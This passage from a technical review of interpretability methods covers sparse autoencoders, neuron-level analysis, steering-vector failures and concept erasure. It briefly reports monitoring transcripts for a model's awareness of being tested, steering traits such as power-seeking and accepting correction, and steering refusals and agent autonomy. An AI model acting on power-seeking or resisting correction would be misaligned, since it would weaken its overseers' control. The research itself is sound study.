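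Their main measure is a restricted version of variance explained. They add latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explains the most remaining variance, and record how well the chosen group reconstructs the manifold. Under capture, the score should be high once the number of latents in the group is about equal to the number of dimensions the manifold occupies.

The first experiment used artificial activations built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in a 128-dimensional space. TopK SAEs captured the shapes best when about four latents could be active at once. They shattered the shapes when fewer could be active and diluted them when many more could. The number of active latents therefore affects what an SAE appears to find, and a researcher studying a real model doesn't know the best number, which may also differ between features in the same layer.

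The test on Llama 3.1 8B used five kinds of SAE trained on layer 19, and included only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. It covered nine concepts, including days, years, colours, temperature, age and political bias. Moving activations step by step between the averages for different values of a concept changed the model's word probabilities smoothly, so the geometry affects the model's output.

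None of this geometry appeared in compact groups of latents. On average, the restricted score levelled off only when the group was much larger than the number of dimensions, which puts these SAEs in the dilution regime. Even perfect capture may take two latents per dimension, because latents can't be negative, but the plateau came well beyond the number of dimensions. The average also includes concepts that Bhalla and colleagues list as lines, such as age and temperature, so it doesn't isolate the effect of curvature. It suggests that SAEs fragment continuous concepts more generally.

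Some latents for years fired on years with a particular last digit, while others carried information about the decade. Each pattern is real, but a researcher who found only the latent for years ending in 7 would have little reason to connect it with the others. Different SAEs also learned different individual latents, but they agreed closely on a manifold's overall layout when Bhalla and colleagues compared only activations on that manifold.

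### Grouping latents after training

Since the information survives in pieces, Bhalla and colleagues tried to reassemble it. They record each latent as sᵢ = +1 when it is active and −1 when it is not, then fit an Ising model, a standard model from physics for interacting on-off units:

probability of a pattern ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of latents and the second over single latents. The term hᵢ (not an activation here) accounts for how often latent i fires overall. Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly latents i and j affect each other after the model accounts for the other latents. A positive J means two latents tend to fire together, as in capture. A strongly negative J means they exclude each other, as the latents for Monday and Tuesday would under shattering. The method groups latents with strong links of either sign.

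They compared the Ising links with four other measures on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising links and the probability that one latent fires given that another does separated the three concepts best. Cosine similarity between decoder directions failed to separate them, which is consistent with the four-latent circle, where neighbouring latents have perpendicular directions. This test was small, but when they applied the Ising method to a whole SAE without labels, it recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one that tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific text.

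Bhalla and colleagues nonetheless call such grouping "a workaround, not a solution". Many latents respond to parts of several concepts, which makes the links between them less clear. If the autoencoder divides a manifold poorly, that also limits what any later grouping can recover.

### The part an SAE leaves out

An SAE's error vector is h − ĥ, the difference between an activation h and its reconstruction ĥ. If the SAE's only problem is that it lacks latents for some features, much of this error should be linearly predictable from h. Suppose a feature lies along a unit vector v, no latent covers it, and everything else in the activation is perpendicular to v. The error then contains (h·v)v, which is a linear function of h.

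In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how well a linear map from activations could predict the error vectors of SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. On new activations, the best-fitting map predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, and about half in typical cases. A linear probe predicted 70–95% of the variance in the size of the error. Larger and smaller SAEs reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly.

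Non-linear error is the part of an SAE's error that the linear map can't predict. In the middle layers studied, it stayed roughly constant as SAEs with the same number of active latents became wider, and only the linear part shrank. If that trend continues, larger SAEs will approach a minimum error that extra latents can't reduce.

Several tests suggest that the linear and non-linear parts of the error differ in kind. A new SAE trained on the non-linear error did modestly worse than one trained on the linear error. It left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54%, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. The size of the non-linear error was also harder to predict from the activation. Engels and colleagues conclude that the non-linear error probably contains fewer features that a larger SAE could still learn. It still affects the model's predictions,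 because restoring either part improved them roughly in proportion to that part's size.

Curved features are one possible source of the remainder. In the circle with eight latents, the SAE misses 5% of the variance, and the best linear map predicts only 5% of that error, so nearly all of it is non-linear. But this error shrinks quickly as the circle gets more latents, whereas the measured remainder didn't shrink as SAEs got wider. If curves are responsible, the extra latents in wider SAEs must be representing something else.

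Features that are single directions can also leave non-linear error. Suppose a latent outputs zero when its feature's value is below 0.5 and the exact value otherwise. A value of 0.3 then leaves an error of 0.3, while a value of 0.8 leaves none, and no linear function of the activation reproduces that pattern. Engels and colleagues partly tested this explanation by keeping the learned directions and replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best latent values. The total error fell by 3–5%, but the non-linear error hardly changed, so a weak encoder is probably not the main cause. Because the search kept the same number of active latents, this test does not rule out errors caused by the sparsity limit.

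### Features that shrink or vanish

An SAE can also misrepresent features that are single directions, even when it reconstructs activations perfectly. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analysed a simplified SAE that has no bias terms or sparsity penalty and uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. They derived an optimal solution under certain assumptions about how the features' directions overlap. In this solution, each latent measures the activation along its own feature's direction and sets negative values to zero.

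In one of their examples, three features have values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has the direction (1, 0), while the other two have opposite directions, (0, 1) and (0, −1). The activation is the sum of each value times its direction, (0.5, 0.2). The three latents are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second feature appears at a fifth of its true value and the third doesn't appear at all. The weakest feature now has the largest latent. Yet the decoder still returns (0.5, 0.2), so the reconstruction error is zero.

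In another example, the three directions are 120° apart and their values are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the latents are 0.3, 0 and 0. The reconstruction loses a quarter of the activation's squared length, so the reconstruction score gives at least some warning.

Both failures require overlapping features to be active together. Cui and colleagues prove that when features are so rare that two are almost never active at once, the optimal SAE recovers them all exactly. In the first example, no method could have recovered the values from a single activation, because 1.0 and 0.8 in opposite directions produce the same activation as 0.2 alone. The theorem therefore describes a limit on the information in the activation as well as a weakness of SAEs. Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the loss to coordinates that mix many features, which improved interpretability in their experiments.

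### Where SAEs work well

The same theory gives the main argument for SAEs. If features are directions that rarely occur together, and the SAE has enough latents, the optimal solution is the true list of features, apart from their order. Korznikov and colleagues found support for this in artificial data, where a TopK SAE recovered nearly every direction when all were equally common. Engels and colleagues found some evidence in real models. If an activation is a sum of many nearly perpendicular features, a linear probe should predict its squared length, and in their tests such probes did so almost perfectly.

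An SAE can also be useful when its list of features is incomplete or incorrect. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes SAEs as a valuable tool for studying safety-relevant behaviour. The researchers start from transcripts in which a model behaves in a concerning way, look for active latents related to concepts such as distress or awareness of being tested, and use those latents to monitor other transcripts. Each latent only has to point to something worth checking, so one that captures just a fragment of a curved feature may be enough. It is riskier to draw conclusions from the absence of a matching latent, for example that the model doesn't represent a concept.

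### Individual neurons as units

Another response is to study the network's own neurons instead of learned latents. Researchers had moved away from neurons because many respond to unrelated inputs. For example, Anthropic (2023), in work that helped popularise SAEs, cited a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Neurons have one advantage over arbitrary directions because an MLP block applies its activation function to each neuron separately. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), but rotating the vector 45° counterclockwise, applying ReLU and rotating back gives (1, −1). The network would therefore compute something different in the rotated coordinates. The residual stream has no such preferred axes.

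Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with SAE latents in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. They kept a small set of units, replaced all the others with their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of it, and neuron circuits were about as small as SAE latent circuits. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP block's output, where the neurons are already mixed together, and circuits in those coordinates were about 100 times larger.

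*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that neurons are mostly understandable. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata found that roughly 90% of neurons had one main role when positive and negative activations were counted separately. The figure depends on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one role, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of another Qwen model, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

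That sparsity varies between models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that, at the same 2.9% limit, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest needed 21.5%. But the largest model has far more neurons, so it needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. A person trying to explain a prediction has to deal with the number of neurons rather than the percentage.

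In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. One Llama neuron responds to prompts that look unrelated, such as one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one asking who wrote the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Part 2* (2026), they found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered models about as well as trained methods.

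Using neurons removes one of the assumptions behind SAEs. An MLP block's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' activations, each multiplied by a fixed vector, plus any fixed offset. This decomposition needs no trained dictionary and leaves no reconstruction error where part of the computation could be lost.

A researcher who labels neurons one at a time can miss a circular feature, just as one who labels SAE latents can. For a point at angle θ on a circle, a simple ReLU neuron computes ReLU(cos(θ − a) − c), where a is the angle of the neuron's direction and c is a threshold. With a suitable threshold, the neuron fires on an arc, as an SAE latent does, but this arc is part of the network itself and not a product of the SAE's sparsity penalty. (Llama and Qwen use gated neurons, which multiply two values computed from the activation, but each neuron's output is still a multiple of one fixed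 vector.)

Finding the relevant neurons can also reintroduce an assumption of linearity. Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by holding the attention weights, the normalisation divisor and part of the activation function constant, although they tested the resulting circuits on the original model. Neurons also cover only the MLP blocks. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to pack extra features into nearly perpendicular directions in the residual stream but not in the neurons. If that is right, reading the residual stream still requires a method for separating overlapping features, which the neuron basis does not provide.

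## Why does adding a steering vector stop working, or work the wrong way?

Steering adds the same vector αv to every activation, where α sets the strength. Sometimes the behaviour barely changes or moves in the opposite direction to the one intended. There are two main causes. One is a failure of linear encoding, in which different inputs need different changes and no single vector suits them all. The behaviour will then move the wrong way on some inputs even when α is small. The other is a failure of linear response, in which the vector is right but the network doesn't respond in proportion to α. If this is the only failure, behaviour that moves the right way at a small α may stop changing or reverse at a larger one.

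### Inputs that need different directions

For each pair of training prompts, let Δᵢ be the activation on the prompt that shows a behaviour minus the activation on the prompt that doesn't. The difference-of-means vector s is the average of these differences. Suppose 60% of the pairs have Δᵢ = (2, 0) and the rest have Δᵢ = (−1, 1), so that s = (0.8, 0.4). Adding s moves the first group of inputs towards the behaviour, because the dot product of s with (2, 0) is 1.6, but moves the other 40% away from the behaviour, because the dot product of s with (−1, 1) is −0.4.

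The average dot product is still positive, at 0.8. It can never be negative, because the average of s·Δᵢ is s·s, the squared length of s. The average movement in activation space on the training pairs will therefore look right no matter how much Δᵢ varies between inputs.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) measured this disagreement in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions. Each dataset covers one trait, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each dataset, Braun computed s at layer 13 from 250 questions, each paired with an answer that shows the trait and one that doesn't. Braun then added s while the model answered 500 new questions, and recorded how much this changed the logit difference (the trait answer's logit minus the other answer's).

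Steering moved this score in the intended direction on average across the datasets, but it moved about a third of individual answers in the opposite direction. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. An average gain of 0.95 could mean that every answer gained 0.95, or that 65% gained 2 and 35% lost 1. The difference matters to someone steering a model away from a harmful behaviour. Braun counts any drop, however small, so some of these reversals probably make no practical difference.

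Steering was more reliable in datasets where the individual differences pointed in roughly the same direction as s. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel, so the more their directions vary, the shorter s is compared with a typical difference. A typical difference was about twice as long as s in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If all the differences in a dataset have the same length, their average cosine similarity with s is one divided by this ratio, which gives about 0.5 (an angle of about 60°) for the most steerable datasets and under 0.25 for the least. The relative spread of the lengths was similar in all the datasets, so Braun attributes the unreliability to the directions of the differences rather than their lengths.

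The link is only a correlation. In another experiment, Braun compared seven designs of training prompt, some of which put an instruction to show or avoid the trait before each question. When these prompts had no answer already filled in, the differences agreed so closely that ten pairs were usually enough to determine the direction of s. Yet the resulting vectors were no more reliable. A shared instruction probably adds the same component to every difference, whether or not the inputs share a direction for the trait. Directional agreement may therefore be a fair way to compare datasets only when they use the same prompt design.

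Vectors from different designs had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but they tended to succeed on the same datasets. Their effects on individual questions agreed much less, and were negatively correlated for some pairs of designs. Two vectors with similar average scores can therefore help on different questions.

A probe might not have revealed which datasets were hard to steer. In those datasets, activations with and without the trait overlapped heavily along s, but logistic regression found another direction that separated them almost completely. This separation is weaker evidence than it looks, because Braun fitted and evaluated the classifier on the same 1,000 activations. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any 1,000 points, whatever their labels.

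Braun counted the wrong-way answers at only one steering strength, so some of them may come from how later layers respond to the vector rather than from a wrong direction. The experiments also cover only one model and only multiple-choice answers.

### Steering along a curve

If activations lie on a curved surface, the best steering direction depends on where an activation starts, as it did for the circle of days. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tries to follow such a surface. It maps each activation into a space whose coordinates are built from squares, cubes and products of the original ones, moves the activation along the difference of means in that space, and maps the result back. It then restores the part of the activation that the mapping could not reproduce. A straight step in the new space is a curved path in the original one, and the path's length and direction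 depend on the starting point.

They first tested the method on artificial data, with two classes of points on patches of a sphere in 512 dimensions. When the sphere was large and the patches nearly flat, the curved path and an ordinary steering vector performed about equally well. As the sphere shrank, the steering vector pushed points farther off the surface. At the highest curvatures, the curved path stayed about three times closer to the surface than the steering vector did. Across all combinations of curvature and dose, the curved path got about as close to the target class as the steering vector, or closer, in 72.9% of cases.

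Raval and colleagues then steered two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and Phi 3.5 mini Instruct. For the first four traits in the table, the numbers are percentage-point changes in the probability of choosing the answer that shows the trait. For the other four, they are changes in a score out of 100 from a language model judge.

| Trait | Phi, straight | Phi, curved | Llama, straight | Llama, curved |
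|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Accepting correction | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

The curved path did better in ten of the sixteen comparisons, worse in five, and the same in one. This is a good result for the method, but the advantage is less consistent than the paper's abstract describes. The largest gap, for accepting correction in Phi, may have arisen because the straight vector was too weak on the multiple-choice questions, since the two methods measure dose in different spaces. Straight steering moved all four multiple-choice traits in Phi by less than 3 points, although it raised the judge's scores in the same model by 61 to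 90.

To explain the gains, Raval and colleagues clustered the Llama activations that did not show acceptance of correction and computed a steering vector for each cluster. These vectors pointed well away from the vector for the whole dataset. This supports the idea that different inputs need different directions, but the researchers did not test whether steering with the cluster vectors works better. Acceptance of correction was also the only multiple-choice trait on which straight steering beat the curved path in Llama, so a single vector can evidently be a good compromise even when the cluster vectors differ from it.

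Their direct measurement of curvature is less convincing. They trained autoencoders to compress activations into a few coordinates, then divided the shortest distance between two points along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between the points' compressed coordinates. They treat a ratio other than 1 as evidence against a flat geometry. But the first distance is in units of activations and the second is in units of compressed coordinates. A flat surface would give a ratio of 3 if the decoder tripled every distance, and a range of ratios if it stretched some directions more than others. The results on artificial data are therefore better evidence that curvature harms steering than the results on language models.

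### How normalisation limits a dose

Even the right direction can stop working because each attention and MLP block normalises its input before using it. Take an activation of length 10 and a unit vector v at right angles to it. Adding a dose d of v gives a vector of length √(100 + d²). In the simplified version of normalisation that divides by length, the results are:

component along v = d/√(100 + d²)

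everything else = 10/√(100 + d²)

The last column of the table shows a score equal to the component along v plus twice everything else. This score represents a behaviour that depends on both the steered concept and other information in the activation. For example, answering a question politely requires both politeness and the content of the question.

| Dose | Component along v | Everything else | Score |
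|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2.12 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.79 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 1.46 |

Doubling the dose from 20 to 40 adds only 0.08 to the component along v, but it nearly halves the rest of the vector. A researcher who raises the dose because the effect has levelled off mostly removes other information. The score rises at first, peaks at a dose of 5 and is below its unsteered value by a dose of 20. So a single normalisation step can reverse the effect of steering, even though v is the right direction and the score is a linear function of the normalised vector.

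Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as the steering strength α grows in a full transformer, the final logits approach those that the output matrix would give for the normalised steering vector alone. Normalisation limits the size of every later block's input, and therefore how much the block can add to the residual stream. The steering term αv has no such limit, so it eventually outweighs everything else in the stream. At that point, the prompt no longer affects the prediction and increasing α further changes almost nothing.

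### Why most tokens' probabilities rise and then fall

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive their result about moderate doses from a simpler model with no normalisation and no later blocks. Its vocabulary is divided into concepts that don't overlap, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token is more likely after contexts from its own concept than after other contexts. The model assigns each context a vector and multiplies it by an output matrix to get the logits. They assume that the trained model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly. These assumptions are unrealistic, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge for mixed contexts and abstract concepts, but the assumptions make it possible to calculate the effect of steering.

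Adding αv changes the logit of token z by α·m(z), plus a constant that is the same for every token and cancels in the softmax. Here m(z) is the token's average log-probability in the contexts that show the target concept, minus its average in the contexts used for contrast. The slope of the token's log-probability is then

d log p(z)/dα = m(z) − average of m over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities

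Steering shifts probability towards tokens with high m, so this average rises with the dose. A token gains probability while the average is below its own m and loses probability once the average has passed it. For three tokens with m = 0, 1 and 2 and starting probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01:

| α | Token with m = 0 | Token with m = 1 | Token with m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
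| 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.84 |

The middle token's probability peaks at α = 2.25. Only the tokens with the highest m keep rising, and only those with the lowest m fall throughout. Tokens of the target concept peak later because they have higher m, and the concept's total probability keeps rising along an S-shaped curve. If the last two tokens both belong to the target concept, their total probability rises from 0.10 to 0.98 over this range. A researcher who tracked only the middle token would conclude that steering had started to work the wrong way.

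Taimeskhanov and colleagues also calculated how steering affects the model's average prediction loss. Near α = 0, the increase in loss is proportional to α², because a perfectly trained model starts at its minimum loss. Halving a small α therefore cuts the increase in loss to about a quarter, while the effect on the concept falls only by about half.

Tests of the theory covered eleven language models, from a small GPT to models with several billion parameters, and twelve concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics. The probabilities of the plotted tokens mostly rose, peaked and fell as the dose increased, and a few tokens dominated at large doses. At a dose of α = 200, the most likely tokens for joy included "happiness" and "laughter". The plots show only the tokens that were most likely at that dose. The prediction loss on a million tokens of web text formed a U shape around a dose of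 zero and levelled off at large doses, as expected.

The share of responses that a judge model rated as showing the concept mostly followed the S-shaped curve. In some cases it departed because punctuation became the most likely next token. The theory thus describes the curve's shape well but does not give a safe steering strength in advance, and in the simplified model the peak's position varies with context.

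### Nearly straight responses at small doses

In some experiments, a model's response changes almost linearly with steering strength. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) steered 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters along directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They measured each model's average rating of the matching statements in a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concept, a straight line fitted the ratings at seven steering strengths with an R² of at least 0.90.

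This is compatible with the normalisation example because the doses were small. Yu and colleagues limited them to 20% of the average activation length at the steered layer. In the example, that is a dose of 2, which gives a normalised component of 0.196, only 2% less than the 0.200 that exact proportionality would give. Yu and colleagues chose the limit to protect the models' general abilities. Within that range, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they tested.

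They also selected layers for linearity. For each model and concept, they steered at every layer, discarded layers with an R² below 0.90 where they could, and kept the remaining layer with the steepest response. The result therefore shows that almost every combination of model and concept has at least one layer with a nearly linear response, not that a typical layer responds this way.

An R² of 0.90 is also compatible with considerable curvature. For example, a score might rise by 1 at a dose of 5%, by 2 at 10% and by only 2.5 at 20%, and fall by the same amounts at negative doses. Doubling the dose from 10% to 20% then adds only a quarter of the increase that proportionality predicts, yet a linear fit has an R² of 0.95. The study also fits average ratings, so individual statements could still move the wrong way. Despite these limits, it is good evidence that small doses can have predictable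 average effects.

### Responses that turn back

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, used larger interventions on Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters. Yap trained linear probes on SAE latents and converted their weights into steering vectors with the SAE's decoder. The model then worked on 50 tasks in which it could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. The vector for autonomy was meant to make it act more and ask less:

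| α | Questions to the user per task | Other tool calls per task | Tasks with no tool call at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

Independent actions rose, levelled off and then vanished as the model stopped producing usable output. At α = 1 the model also produced more questions than before, the opposite of the intended effect, but with only 50 tasks this could be chance.

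One of Yap's measures counts a task as autonomous if the model doesn't ask the user any questions. At α = 5, the model would get a perfect score on this measure even though it no longer did anything. At α = 2, the vectors for persistence and risk-taking appeared to raise autonomy on the same measure more than the autonomy vector did (1.29 standard deviations compared with 0.94), but Yap found that they mostly stopped the model from asking questions without leading it to act instead.

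Whether the effect of steering changes direction as the dose increases can also depend on the measure. For a vector meant to encourage tool use, Yap reports that intermediate doses made performance worse before a high dose produced a new mode of behaviour. The share of tasks with no tool call followed that pattern, going from 38% without steering to 52%, 58% and 26% at doses of 1, 2 and 3. But the average number of tool calls, excluding questions to the user, rose at every step, from 0.30 to 0.72, 1.48 and 4.00. The standardised effect rose from 0.32 to 0.63 and then fell to 0.39, because at the highest dose the variation between tasks grew faster than the average.

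### Doses that don't carry over from chat to agents

A dose that works in one setting may be too small or too large in another. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured full dose-response curves for vectors that induce or suppress refusals, in ordinary chat and when the model worked as an agent with tools. Researchers often summarise the comparison by dividing the effect in the agent setting by the effect in chat at a single dose. In all five cases where Pinto could score this ratio, it was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others. For inducing refusals in Qwen 2.5 7B, it ranged from 10.05 to 0.84.

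The ratio varies so much because the curves have similar upper limits but rise at different doses. Qwen reached half of the full effect at a dose of 20.6 as an agent and 33.0 in chat. Between those doses, the agent has mostly responded and the chat model has not, so the ratio is large, but it is close to 1 once both curves level off. A researcher who tested only one dose could conclude that agents are far more sensitive to steering than chat models, or slightly less sensitive, depending on the dose.

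Fitting a standard curve doesn't solve the problem if the response rises and then falls. In OLMo 2 7B, the agent's response to a vector for inducing refusals rose to 0.995 at a dose of 30 and dropped to −0.005 at 43, after its output had become incoherent. The fitted S-shaped curve sloped downward and placed the agent's midpoint about 20 units above the one for chat. Using the dose at which the measured responses first crossed one half placed the agent's midpoint 3.6 units below the one for chat. Pinto excluded this case from the main results, although it would have been the largest positive shift in the study.

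### Similar directions with different effects

Steering along a direction can also fail because the later layers that matter for a particular answer don't use that direction. In a note from May 2026, Anthropic researchers compared two features in one of their models that were both active on the word "green" and on text about green things. They had found the features with a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but reconstructs the outputs of MLP blocks. When they asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

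The researchers traced the difference to the later features each one influenced. The effective feature was connected to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The other was connected to features for the colour codes used in web design. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. If steering fails on one prompt, that is therefore weak evidence that the direction has no effect on others.

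They then tested whether such connections help to predict which features will steer. In each of ten groups, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked three to five similar features, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt. A score of 0 means always ranking the right feature first, and guessing gives 0.5. Claude averaged 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most. Adding the downstream connections improved this to 0.381, and adding the output tokens that each feature promotes improved it to 0.355. The gain is modest and the test was small, but the first score shows that the usual description of a feature reveals little about its effect.

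A probe's accuracy may not predict how well its vector steers the model. Yap's probes for risk-taking and tool use read the same SAE at the same layer and were almost equally accurate, with R² values of 0.795 and 0.792. Adding the tool-use vector led the model to take more actions, but adding the risk-taking vector only suppressed the model's questions.

Steering can fail because the vector is added at the wrong time. When Yap added the autonomy vector at α = 2 only while the model was generating text, the average number of independent actions was 0.32, almost the same as without steering. Adding it only while the model processed the prompt raised the average to 1.16, and adding it throughout raised it to 2.10. Yap concludes that this model's processing of the prompt determines whether it acts or asks. Three-quarters of the model's layers use a recurrent mechanism instead of standard attention,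 so the result may not hold for an ordinary transformer.

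## Why can a concept survive after its direction has been projected out?

Projection ablation sets an activation's component along a direction to zero, and researchers often use it to check whether a model relies on a concept. If the model's behaviour hardly changes, the concept may not have mattered, the rest of the activation may still contain it, or later layers may compensate for the loss.

### What linear erasure guarantees

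A concept can survive because the researcher removed the wrong direction. Suppose activations average (0, 0) without the concept and (2, 1) with it, and the second coordinate is so noisy that a probe puts almost all its weight on the first. Projecting out the probe's direction removes the first coordinate, but the averages still differ by 1 in the second, so a new probe can still detect the concept. Iterative nullspace projection therefore trains a new probe after each removal and projects out its direction too.

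In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) call a concept linearly guarded if no linear predictor of it has a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss function. They show that a linear eraser achieves this if and only if it makes the average activation the same for every value of the concept.

Half of the proof shows that if all classes have the same average activation, a linear predictor can do no better than giving one fixed prediction every time. For a convex loss, a predictor's average loss on a class is at least the loss of its average prediction. Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction for a class equals its prediction for the class's average activation, which is the same for every class.

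For a yes-or-no concept, the LEACE edit simplifies to

h′ = h − (w·(h − μ))δ

Here μ is the mean activation, δ is the difference between the two class means, and w is Σ⁻¹δ rescaled so that w·δ = 1, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. LEACE measures the concept with the weights of a linear probe and subtracts it along the difference of means, whereas projection ablation uses one direction for both. LEACE changes the activations less than any other linear edit that makes the class means equal. To remove information about 18 parts of speech from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Iterative nullspace projection removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a probe could still predict the part of speech better than chance afterwards.

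Researchers normally train probes with convex losses, but accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 in one class, while in the other it is −1 two-thirds of the time and 2 the rest. Both averages are 0, so the concept is linearly guarded. Yet a cut-off at −0.5 classifies 83% of examples correctly if the classes are equally common. A probe trained in the usual way would not find this cut-off, because its loss is lowest when it ignores the coordinate.

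The usual check on an eraser can also be uninformative. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fully trained linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, whatever else the activations contain. That score therefore confirms the algebra but doesn't show whether other methods can still recover the concept.

### Two circles with the same centre

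A non-linear classifier can recover a concept that is perfectly guarded against linear classifiers. Suppose activations without the concept lie on a circle of radius 1, those with it lie on a circle of radius 2, and all angles are equally likely. Both classes have mean (0, 0), so linear guardedness already holds and LEACE leaves every activation unchanged. But the squared length of an activation is 1 without the concept and 4 with it, so a threshold of 2.5 on squared length separates the classes perfectly.

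The model's own later layers are non-linear readers too. For an activation (x, y), four ReLU neurons can compute

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + ReLU(y) + ReLU(−y) = |x| + |y|

This sum is between 1 and 1.41 on the inner circle and between 2 and 2.83 on the outer one, so a single MLP block could turn the concept back into a linear signal. (Normalisation would remove the difference in length if these were the only two coordinates, but would have little effect if they were two among thousands.) The BlueDot network did something similar with its country feature.

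Projecting out one direction can leave a concept readable from another. Removing x collapses the inner circle to values of y between −1 and 1, and the outer circle to values between −2 and 2. Two-thirds of the outer points have |y| above 1, so a classifier with a cutoff at |y| = 1 is still right 83% of the time. To remove the concept completely, a projection must remove both dimensions, which also removes anything the angle represents.

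Because later layers can rebuild a linear signal, Belrose and colleagues also developed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. They fit the erasers in order, each on activations changed by the earlier ones. In LLaMA 7B, scrubbing parts of speech raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model relies on linearly readable parts of speech. But SAL, another eraser that removes the concept's linear signal, raised the loss to 3.24. SAL changes the activations more, so most of that increase comes from damage to other information. Even with LEACE, a block can still use the concept non-linearly between erasures.

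### Leakage in language models

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) measured how much non-linear information remains after LEACE. It used middle-layer activations from 13 language models (0.5 to 27 billion parameters) on short professional biographies labelled with the person's gender. After LEACE, a small MLP probe still predicted gender with 74.3% accuracy on average, compared with 53.9% for always choosing the more common gender. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probe's accuracy reached 88.9%.

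Part of the leakage came from differences in spread, as in the two circles, where both coordinates vary more in one class than in the other. When Avitan and colleagues also removed the two directions along which the variances of the two genders differed most, the average accuracy fell to 68.7%. That drop is about a quarter of the amount by which accuracy had exceeded guessing. The rest must come from differences in spread along other directions or from more complicated patterns.

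The probe sometimes missed information that was there. In Gemma 3 12B, it scored 53.9% after LEACE, which looks like perfect erasure, but 60.6% after two more directions were removed. Removing directions can't add information about gender, so the first score understated how much remained. A chance-level score from a non-linear probe shows only that this probe, with this training, found nothing.

### Erasers for non-linear readers

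Early methods for blocking non-linear readers mapped each activation to a longer list of features, such as squares and products of its coordinates, and then erased the concept linearly from that list. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this blocks only readers that are linear in the chosen features. A reader that applies a further non-linear function to those features may still recover the concept.

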